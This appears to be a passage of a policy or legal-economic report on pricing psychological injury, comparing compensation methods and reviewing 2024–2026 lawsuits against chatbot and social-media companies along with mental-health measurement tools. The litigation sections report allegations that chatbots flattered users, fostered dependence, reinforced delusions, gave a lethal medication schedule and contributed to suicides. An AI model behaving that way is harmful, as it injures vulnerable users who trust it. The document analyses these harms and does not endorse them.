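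The office manager's claim is also small enough to fall well below most caps. Caps reduce the largest awards, and they affect some kinds of injury more than others. Studdert, Yang and Mello (2004), in *Are Damages Caps Regressive?*, examined large malpractice verdicts in California, which then had a $250,000 cap on non-economic damages. The cap took seven times as much money from people with grave injuries as from people with minor ones, and the largest proportional cuts were for injuries that consisted mainly of pain and disfigurement. A cap would probably also take a large share of the award for a severe mental injury with few bills.

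### Fixed tariffs

A tariff gives everyone in the same category the same sum. Britain's scheme for victims of violent crime switched to one after a 1995 statute, which broke the link with the damages that courts award, according to *Compensating deserving victims of violent crime* (2018). The current sums for mental injury are in the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority's *Eligibility for injury payments*:

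| Disabling mental injury | Payment |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks up to 28 weeks | £1,000 |
| 28 weeks up to 2 years | £2,400 |
| 2 years up to 5 years | £6,200 |
| 5 years or more, not permanent | £13,500 |
| Permanent, moderately disabling | £19,000 |
| Permanent, seriously disabling | £27,000 |

Under the scheme, the office manager would receive £2,400, the same as someone whose fractured thumb leaves a significant continuing disability. He would get nothing for lost pay, because he was off work for about 26 weeks and that payment starts only after 28, as Brown explains in an article for the Legal Action Group. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority applies the same threshold to special expenses, so he could not recover his therapy bill from it either. A court that chose the middle of the English bracket would award him £35,465 in total.

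A clerk can apply this tariff with a diagnosis and two dates, but it ignores severity unless the injury is permanent. Someone who spends their savings and wrecks their marriage during three weeks of mania gets nothing, while someone with a much milder illness gets £2,400 if it disables them for seven months. The sums are also low because the scheme has a modest purpose. In its guide to an earlier version, the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority told applicants that an award can never fully compensate them and is given in recognition of public sympathy.

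English whiplash claims also use a tariff. Under the original 2021 figures, a minor psychological injury added between £20 and £130 to the payment for whiplash. The government's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* says that people with only shock or travel anxiety, and no physical or recognised psychological injury, receive nothing.

### Rating how well someone functions

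The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans a monthly sum based on how disabled they are. It rates mental disorders at 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100%, and the federal *Schedule of ratings—Mental disorders* (eCFR) defines each rating by the disorder's effect on work and social life. At 30%, a person generally functions satisfactorily but sometimes cannot do their job. At 50% they are less reliable and productive, and at 70% they have deficiencies in most areas of life. A 100% rating requires total impairment at work and socially, with symptoms such as persistent delusions.

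Suppose the office manager were an American veteran with no dependants, and the VA rated him 70% disabled for the six months he was off work and 30% for the other twelve. Blake (2026) reported in *Veterans disability benefits are increasing next year* that Veterans United, a mortgage lender, projected monthly payments of $1,873.55 and $572.36 for those ratings from December 2026. The projection used the 3.6% increase that Congress has since approved. At those rates he would receive 6 × $1,873.55 + 12 × $572.36 = $18,110, or about £13,900. He would receive about £7,900 if he were rated 30% throughout, and about £25,900 if he were rated 70% throughout.

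This sum isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the ratings are meant to reflect lost earning capacity. The government sets the payment for each rating level separately, and a veteran rated 50% receives about 29% of what a veteran rated 100% does. The government could change the payments without changing the medical descriptions. Australian workers' compensation schemes also rate psychiatric impairment in percentages.

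The choice of scale can greatly change a person's rating. In 2022 the VA proposed to rate people in five areas: cognition, relationships, tasks and life activities, getting around, and self-care. *How VA Rates Mental Disorders* (2025), a handout from the veterans' website HadIt, compares the current formula with this proposal, which the VA had not finalised by then. Under the proposal, a severe problem in two areas would be enough for a 100% rating. Someone with a diagnosis who had lost their friends and dropped out of college might go from 50 or 70% to 100% without any change in their condition.

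### Years of healthy life

Health economists multiply the length of an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death) to get the years of healthy life lost, then multiply those years by a sum of money per year.

*Disability Weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 Study* (Salomon and colleagues, 2015) derived the weights from surveys of about 60,000 people, who read descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. A statistical model turned these choices into weights, including 0.145 for mild depression, 0.396 for moderate and 0.658 for severe. The office manager's 1.5 years of moderate depression therefore count as 1.5 × 0.396 = 0.594 lost years of healthy life.

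The money value depends on whose figure one uses. The UK Treasury's guidance for judging public projects values a year of full health at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. The body that decides which drugs England's health service should buy uses a threshold nearer £30,000, since it must consider what else the same budget could pay for. His depression is therefore worth £41,580 at the Treasury's figure and £17,820 at £30,000.

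This method can value a short, severe episode that the criminal injuries tariff does not cover. The same study gives a manic episode a weight of 0.492, so three weeks of mania is a loss of 3/52 × 0.492 = 0.028 years of full health, or about £2,000 at the Treasury's rate. That sum does not include the loss of the savings or the marriage.

American courts have mostly refused to hear economists calculate the value of lost enjoyment of life from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. In Mercado v. Ahmed (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an economist who had done this for a boy. Karapanou and Visscher (2010), in *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages*, argue that courts should use healthy life years to assess pain and suffering damages, because that would at least make the reasoning explicit and consistent.

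### The results side by side

| Method | What it needs | Office manager |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided jury | Persuasive evidence | No predictable sum |
| Per-day sum | Start and end dates, a daily rate | £13,700 to £109,600 |
| Multiple of medical bills | Bills | £6,000 to £20,000 |
| English bracket | Diagnosis, evidence on six factors, past awards | £7,740 to £25,190 |
| Criminal injuries tariff | Diagnosis, duration | £2,400 |
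| Veterans' rating | Diagnosis, level of impairment, duration | £7,900 to £25,900 |
| Healthy life years | Duration, a weight, a value per year | £17,800 to £41,600 |

The highest figure is about 46 times the lowest, mostly because a lawyer chose the daily rate behind the highest and a government chose to offer only a token payment for the lowest. Five of the ranges overlap between about £17,800 and £20,000. This overlap doesn't confirm that £18,000 is correct, because the methods have different purposes and the figure based on medical bills would rise if his therapist charged more.

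### Does it matter that suffering has no market price?

The obvious objection is that these methods don't measure anything. A second-hand car has a price because people buy and sell such cars, but nobody sells 18 months of depression. Money also can't undo the harm the way it can replace a car.

Psychologists have found that the difficulty lies mostly in choosing a dollar amount. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave 899 Texans descriptions of companies whose products had injured people. The participants agreed closely on how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severely to punish it on a numbered scale, but disagreed widely on the punishment in dollars. The study was about punishment, so it is only indirect evidence about suffering, but jurors valuing depression must also turn a judgment of "bad" or "very bad" into a number with no upper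 limit.

Defenders of brackets and tariffs reply that a consistent convention is enough. A speeding fine has no naturally correct amount either, and people accept it if it rises with the speed and is the same for everyone. A convention treats similar claimants alike and makes the average cost of a claim easier for insurers to estimate. If a few very large verdicts made the standard deviation of awards (their typical distance from the average) three times the average, an insurer would need about 900 past claims to estimate the average to within 10%, typically. If every claim were like the office manager's and the awards were spread evenly across the English moderate bracket, it would need about ten.

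Someone still has to choose the level of awards under the convention. In 1999 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England, recommended raising awards for serious injuries by 50 to 100%, after a survey of what the public thought fair. The Court of Appeal raised the largest awards by a third in Heil v Rankin (2000), with smaller increases below that and none for awards under £10,000. Insurers who had sold policies based on the old figures had to pay the new ones for the same injuries.

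The size of the award also affects deterrence. If it is far below what people lose, a company may find it cheaper to pay claims than to make its product safer. Some economists argue that customers rarely buy insurance against suffering, so they would not choose to pay for it through higher product prices. That is a reasonable argument about compensation, but it doesn't show how much a company should spend to prevent harm.

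### Valuing dependence without a diagnosis

Over a year, the companion app user in the previous section lost her friends and her training course, but she has no diagnosis. The English brackets, the criminal injuries tariff and the veterans' scale would all exclude her. Even a 0% veterans' rating requires a formal diagnosis.

The exclusion is a legal choice, because the descriptions of severity would fit her fairly well. Criminal injuries officials count a mental injury as disabling if it substantially affects day-to-day activities, and their examples include school performance and social relationships. The English factors cover education, family and friends. A court that dropped the diagnosis requirement, as Canada's has, could use any of these descriptions to judge how severe her harm is. But it would have no past awards for chatbot dependence to guide the amount, so the first few judges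 would have to set the level of compensation as well as apply it.

In principle, the health economists' method needs only a weight and a duration, not a diagnosis, but their surveys have not produced a weight for dependence on a chatbot. Cannabis dependence might be a rough substitute, with a weight of 0.039 when mild and 0.266 when moderate or severe. At the Treasury's £70,000, her year would be worth £2,730 or £18,620. Her claim would then depend almost entirely on whether her dependence was mild, and on whether dependence on a chatbot is anything like dependence on cannabis.

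English discrimination law offers a closer precedent. Employment tribunals compensate injury to feelings, such as humiliation and distress, without requiring a diagnosis, and can add a separate sum for psychiatric damage, as the Employment Tribunal set out in *Ms Rowena Owens v Network Rail Ltd* (2025). For claims brought from April 2025, the bands for injury to feelings ran from £1,200 to £60,700, with more in exceptional cases. Other courts also sometimes separate injury to feelings from psychiatric injury. Clyde & Co's *EWJ v TVP* describes a 2026 abuse case in which the court awarded £135,000 for psychiatric injury and a combined £25,000 for injury to feelings and aggravated damages.

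The discrimination bands show that judges can value distress consistently enough to run a compensation system. The bands work partly because claimants must first prove a distinct wrong, which limits how many people can claim. A similar scheme for chatbots would need a legal rule that companies must follow. A legislature could then set a minimum payment for breaking it, as California has in its companion chatbot law.

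## What have the lawsuits over chatbots and addictive platforms settled so far?

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit over psychological harm from a chatbot had reached a verdict, and no court had set a level of compensation. The best-known case ended in a private settlement. The closest thing to a public price comes from a social media case, in which a Los Angeles jury awarded damages for the harm to one young woman.

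### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had made a $2.7 billion deal with the company shortly before. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, which lets relatives sue when someone else's wrong has caused a death.

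The judge let her claims about the app's design go ahead in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused the death. The judge also declined to decide so early whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. The parties later settled without publishing the terms, so the court resolved neither question.

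Other claimants may struggle to collect much from Character.AI. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October and is looking for a buyer. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", though it had also struggled to make money. Chapter 11 normally freezes lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. Unless an insurer has to pay, even a claimant with a fully documented injury might receive only a fraction of the claim's value.

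The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the evidence supports it, this allegation could be important, because a design-defect claim often depends on showing that a safer design was practical. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

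### The coordinated California cases

Raine is now one of a group of California lawsuits against OpenAI that a single judge manages together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve cases in February, over the Raine family's objection, and they are now known as proceeding No. 5431. Each claimant still has to prove their own injury and losses. The order also paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound until a judge had taken charge of the group. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

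The lawyers who asked for coordination started with eight cases. Five concern people who died, and three were brought by surviving users who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Several cases filed in October 2026 follow the same pattern. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, says that two of its new clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, suffered psychosis after months of conversations and are now recovering. A third case concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide. His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause, presumably because they expect OpenAI to look for another cause.

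In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers argued that ChatGPT fosters dependence through its memory for personal details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. But in the eight original cases they present dependence as the route to a death or a delusion, and nobody is suing over dependence alone. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have good reason to frame the cases this way, since the law rarely compensates dependence without a diagnosis. If these cases produce verdicts, they will help put a price on a crisis or a psychotic episode but will offer very little guidance on compensating someone for a year lost to dependence.

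The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says that it provides a service, and strict liability applies to products. The families answer that they are challenging design decisions, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. If OpenAI wins this argument in San Francisco, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove both that ChatGPT was dangerous and that the company was careless.

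The lawyers also pointed out that all eight original cases involve the same version of ChatGPT, which was a reason to handle them together. For anyone insuring the company, this is an example of accumulation risk, because evidence that the version was defective would strengthen every claim from the people who used it.

OpenAI also faces a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT's design deluded the mentally unwell man and pushed him towards violence, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case because the state proceedings might not resolve all of it, as the Daily Journal reports in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal courts may therefore reach different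 conclusions about similar facts.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The case spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

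Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They filed separate suits but share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI misled the public, and parents in particular, about how safe ChatGPT is. The states' examples of harm include suicide, paranoia, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. All nine state cases are at an early stage.

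A state that sues on this basis has to prove that the company misled consumers, but not that ChatGPT made any particular person ill. The law often sets the penalty per violation. If the maximum is $10,000 per violation, and a court counts each of 100,000 users who read a misleading safety claim as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 billion, however many of those users became ill.

The states may still help individual claimants indirectly, because state lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal safety tests and complaint records, some of which could become public at a trial.

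### The cases over medical advice

The Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment sued OpenAI in a California state court in July 2026. Law360 reports that the chatbot often combined its medical advice with spiritual guidance, which may help him explain why he trusted it.

In a more serious case that followed in October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine keeping her alive, and that she died. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A court that agreed could hold the advice to the standard for doctors, which is a much clearer test than whether a conversation was too flattering.

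Neither case is likely to provide a price for mental suffering alone. A blood clot and a death are physical injuries, which American courts have long experience valuing. Even if both claimants win large sums, an insurer would learn little about what a jury might award someone whose depression worsened after bad advice.

### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman identified in court by her initials, said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood and that they had made her depression worse. She sued Snap, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, so Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

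The companies argued that K.G.M.'s problems had other causes, mainly difficulties in her family and at school. But under California law, a defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in causing an injury, not the only cause. The jurors could therefore have believed much of what the companies said about her childhood and still found against them. They were supposed to compensate her only for the harm that the companies caused, but the size of the award doesn't show how they separated that from the harm she would have suffered anyway.

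The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the companies have appealed. Even if the award survives, it won't bind any other jury.

K.G.M.'s case is the closest so far to that of the companion app user in the previous sections, because both involve months or years of compulsive use and no physical injury. Social media claimants focus on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, since other users posted most of the content. Claimants in the OpenAI cases treat memory, flattery and constant availability as the equivalent features. They also have the advantage that OpenAI's own software produced the words they complain about, which they can read to a jury.

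The companion app user also has some disadvantages compared with K.G.M., who started using the platforms as a child. Jurors may have less sympathy for a 26-year-old who deleted an app and chose to reinstall it. K.G.M. also blamed the platforms for worsening a recognised illness, while the companion app user has no diagnosis. Her lawyer could use the Los Angeles verdict to argue that compulsive design can be negligent, but not to predict an award.

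### The trials that did not happen

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending against the social media companies. Judges handle them partly through test cases, called bellwethers, in which a few claimants go to trial first and both sides use the results to negotiate the rest. So far the companies have let only one young claimant's case in the Los Angeles group reach a verdict.

YouTube settled with a minor in June 2026, a month before the next scheduled trial, on confidential terms (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). The two teenagers whose cases followed K.G.M.'s either settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district chosen for a trial settled with all the companies.

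The second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection but ended in settlements before a jury heard any evidence. The claimants, S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, said they had begun watching YouTube as early as age three and had joined the other platforms at around nine. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection began on 28 October, and with K.D.B. two days after it began. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with both teenagers on 2 November, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported.

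Meta also settled with the states in August 2026, in the middle of a trial in Oakland, and agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. Reports differ on the maximum payment. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) relied on court records and reported a maximum of $16.8 billion for 47 states. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* put it at $17.1 billion, and the Reuters report in Claims Journal put it at $18 billion for settlements with nearly every state and territory. Meta may end up paying less than the maximum.

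### What an actuary can take from this

An actuary, who estimates costs for an insurer, would find few usable numbers in all this litigation.

| Sum | Who owes it | What it is for | Use in pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Meta and YouTube, to K.G.M. | Compensation for one person's injury | The cost of one claim, if it survives the appeal |
| $3 million | Meta and YouTube, to K.G.M. | Punishment | Little, since California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages |
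| Up to $18 billion | Meta, to states and territories | Ending the states' claims | None as the cost of an individual claim |
| $25 billion | Meta, to New Mexico | Penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech | None, as it does not concern mental injury |
| Not public | Social media companies, Character.AI and Google, to individuals | Ending private claims | None until somebody discloses the sums |

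Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico penalty. The jury in the $25 billion case was not asked to value anyone's distress, but people will probably add that sum to lists of what social media companies owe for harming teenagers, because it came from the same company in the same year.

K.G.M.'s $3 million in compensation is about £2.3 million, or 15 times the top of England's bracket for severe psychiatric injury. The comparison is imperfect because her award may cover treatment as well as suffering. Still, an insurer that used English awards to price American claims would probably charge far too little.

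An insurer that assumed every American claim would cost $3 million could make a mistake of similar size in the other direction. One trial win is weak evidence of how often claimants would win, since it could easily happen even if they won only a quarter of trials. Test cases are also not a random sample, because each side wants the early trials to involve cases that suit it.

If 5% of the pending claims are as strong as K.G.M.'s and cost $3 million each, 45% settle for $100,000 each, and the other half receive nothing, the average is 0.05 × $3,000,000 + 0.45 × $100,000 = $195,000 per claim, about a fifteenth of the only public award. These percentages are invented, and the public record doesn't contain enough information to tell whether they are roughly right.

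The private settlement amounts would mislead an actuary even if they leaked, because a company that settles a test case is also paying to avoid the effect of a verdict on all the others. If 3,000 similar claims are pending, the company might expect a loss at the next trial to add $20,000 to the cost of settling each one. It might expect a win to save only $5,000 on each, because other claimants could say that the losing teenager's life was unlike theirs. If a win and a loss are equally likely, going to trial would add an average of $7,500 to each claim, or $22.5 million in total. The company could sensibly pay one teenager several million dollars to avoid the trial, even if a jury would have valued her injury at a tenth of that.

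The states' settlement also doesn't set a price per harmed teenager, because the parties could sign it without agreeing on how many teenagers were harmed, and the money goes to the states. The United States has roughly 25 million people aged 12 to 17, so $18 billion comes to about $720 each. If social media had seriously harmed one in a hundred of them, the settlement would come to $72,000 per harmed teenager, and if it had harmed one in ten, $7,200.

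## How well can the harm itself be measured?

Counting the harmed teenagers behind a settlement like Meta's requires an instrument that can distinguish a harmed person from one who is only unhappy. To pay them fairly, the instrument must also measure how severe the harm is. For chatbots, the candidates are existing clinical questionnaires and interviews, newer questionnaires about dependence on AI, and software that searches conversation logs for warning signs.

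### What makes an instrument good

A reliable instrument gives the same answer when nothing has changed. The GAD-7 is a seven-question form that scores anxiety from 0 to 21. *Depression, anxiety and their comorbidity in the Swedish general population* reports a correlation of 0.83 between people's scores on two occasions, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is good for a questionnaire, but one person's score is still noisy. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error in a single score is 5 × √(1 − 0.83) ≈ 2.06 points. Both scores contain this error, so a person's score has to move by about 1.96 × √2 × 2.06 ≈ 5.7 points before we can be 95% confident that the change is real. Clinicians often treat a change of about 4 points as the smallest that matters to a patient, so a change that matters can be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

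The noise matters much less in group averages. In a trial with 500 people in each group, a difference of about 0.6 points between the averages would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The GAD-7 is therefore more useful to a researcher or an insurer than to a judge assessing one claimant.

A valid instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. A depression questionnaire with many questions about sleep and tiredness might give consistent results and still wrongly flag new parents as depressed. Researchers usually test validity by comparing a questionnaire's results with those of a diagnostic interview. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the questionnaire flags, and specificity is the share of well people it does not flag.

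A measure used for compensation must also detect exaggeration, because claimants gain from a high score. Anyone can get the maximum score on the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, by ticking "nearly every day" for all nine symptoms. Psychologists who assess claimants often use longer tests that include symptoms real patients rarely report, and treat a high count of these as a sign of possible exaggeration. In a 2002 survey by Mittenberg and colleagues, American neuropsychologists estimated that 29% of their personal injury cases involved probable exaggeration or faking. That figure is a professional opinion, not a count of proven cases, but it is high enough to matter to an insurer.

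### Why a screening score is not a diagnosis

The PHQ-9 asks how often each symptom has bothered someone in the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27. The usual threshold for possible depression is 10. Measured against interviews in which a clinician can ask follow-up questions, that threshold has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*.

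Suppose 1,000 people fill in the form and 100 of them have major depression. The form flags 85 of those 100, but it also flags 15% of the other 900, which is 135 people. Only 85 of the 220 people flagged, or 39%, have the condition. A company that surveyed its users with this form and counted everyone flagged would report more than twice as many cases as there were.

The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of positive screening results that are wrong. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* found that a GAD-7 score cutoff of 7 or more correctly classified 79% of teenagers with generalised anxiety disorder and 81% of those without it. Yet only 4.5% of those who screened positive had the disorder, because only about 1% of the whole group did.

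The best threshold also varies between groups. The usual GAD-7 threshold for generalised anxiety disorder is 10, but *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* found that 5 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity among 1,467 people in Latvian primary care. For the PHQ-9, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and found that the best threshold in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18. Much of this spread is probably chance, since the median study included only 28 people with major depression. Even so, either side in a lawsuit could cite a published study to support a threshold that suited its case.

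Besides counting symptoms, a clinician making a diagnosis has to decide whether they disrupt the person's life, and whether a bereavement, a physical illness or a drug explains them better. The diagnosis also depends on the type of interview. A semi-structured interview lets a clinician probe and use judgment, while in a fully structured one the interviewer reads out a script (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*). The PHQ-9's sensitivity falls to between 67% and 75% when researchers compare it with scripted interviews, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*.

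Clinicians also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. In field trials for the current American diagnostic manual, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual style. Kappa was 0.28 for major depression, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.56 for the main form of bipolar disorder. Structured interviews usually produce higher agreement. Still, the legal systems that require a diagnosis rely on a test that is considerably more reliable for mania than for depression.

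Two other instruments measure things that these forms miss. The Columbia scale classifies suicidal thoughts on five levels, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent, and separately records attempts and preparations. In its 2011 validation study, Posner and colleagues found that it closely matched an independent expert panel's classification of suicidal behaviour. The scale works well for describing a crisis that someone is willing to talk about, but it is much less useful for predicting a suicide attempt, because attempts are rare and even most people at high risk do not make one in any given month.

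The World Health Organization's disability questionnaire, WHODAS 2.0, measures how well people function through 36 questions about difficulties over the past 30 days with understanding, getting around, self-care, getting along with people, household or work tasks, and taking part in community life. In the organisation's own field studies, people who took it twice got very similar scores (test-retest reliability was 0.98). The 26-year-old companion app user has no diagnosis, but she would probably score badly on relationships, tasks and community life. The score would show that her life had become harder but not why, and she could exaggerate because she would fill in the form herself.

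### Scales for dependence on a chatbot

Researchers have begun to write questionnaires that measure dependence on chatbots. Many are based on the standard symptoms of addiction, such as craving, failed attempts to stop and neglect of other activities. The LLM-D12, published in 2025, has six questions about relying on a chatbot for decisions and thinking, and six about treating it as a companion. Its developers validated it on 526 people in the UK. The distinction is useful because a programmer who can't work without a chatbot and a lonely person who can't sleep without one might get the same score on a general dependence scale.

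The developers found that answers to the scale's 12 questions fall into two consistent groups. Showing that a high score means harm is much harder. No scale of this kind has an accepted threshold above which dependence impairs people's lives. To set one, researchers would have to give the scale to several hundred users, have interviewers who did not know the scores assess how well each person was functioning, and look for the score above which impairment became common.

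They would also need to agree on what to look for. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that when people use AI for decisions, overreliance has a fairly clear threshold, which is accepting a wrong answer. There is no such test when people use AI for comfort. The paper defines emotional overreliance by its character, such as whether it is compulsive or crowds out other people, rather than by hours of use.

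Their study of real conversations shows how much measured rates depend on what is counted. Users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, donated their chat histories, and five annotators labelled the 114 conversations that were not purely role-play. Behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of these conversations but in 9.8% of users' individual messages. Observable harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12. These figures are not rates for all users, because the participants volunteered and the annotators could not see harm that users did not mention to the chatbot.

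The World Health Organization's entry for gaming disorder offers a medical model for a stricter definition. It requires impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other activities, continued gaming despite bad consequences, and significant impairment, normally for at least 12 months. If "gaming" is replaced with "talking to a chatbot", the companion app user seems to qualify, since she deleted the app twice, lost her friends and her course, and carried on for a year. This definition would exclude people who merely use a chatbot a lot, but it would also exclude someone who lost their job after four months.

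### Whether "AI psychosis" is a diagnosis

"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for delusions that emerge or intensify during sustained chatbot use, but say that it is not a formal clinical label and does not match any existing diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also calls it "not an established diagnostic entity".

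This matters less to a claimant than it might seem, because the patients usually receive another diagnosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She left hospital with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which psychiatrists use when someone is clearly psychotic but does not, or does not yet, fit a more specific category. An English court would probably accept that diagnosis as a recognised illness, and a European court would probably accept it as medically recognised damage.

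The missing label matters much more for counting, because hospitals record diagnoses as codes. With no code for chatbot-linked psychosis, researchers have to search clinicians' notes. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder at a medical centre in Nashville, covering December 2022 to April 2026. Two raters judged whether a chatbot had made the psychosis worse. They agreed on 86.1% of classifications, and a third person settled the rest. This identified 28 patients among the 215,712 people who had received mental health care, or 0.013%. All 28 had conventional diagnoses, most often unspecified psychosis (8), schizophrenia (7) or bipolar disorder with psychotic features (7).

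PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that a Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 38 patients (0.07%) with documented harm from chatbot use, mostly delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. That is five times the Nashville rate, partly because the Danish team counted more kinds of harm. Both rates are probably too low, since they include only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down.

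Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because their 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of all ChatGPT users in one week. The exact match between the Danish figure and OpenAI's is a coincidence for the same reason.

### What the logs can show

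In October 2025 OpenAI used its records of conversations to estimate how many of its users were in trouble. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the signs appeared in these shares of users active in a given week, and of all messages:

| Sign | Users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
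| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods developed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. At the old rates, that many users would include about 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. Those rates may no longer apply, because OpenAI had already changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and the users may have changed too.

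The attachment estimate is about 400 times lower than the 63.2% that Nguyen and colleagues found. Most of the gap comes from comparing a general assistant with companion apps, and one week with a whole chat history. Some of it must come from different definitions, but researchers can't tell how much until they agree on a threshold.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This doesn't support the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians weren't judging whether the users were ill. If about half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so 71 to 77% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54.

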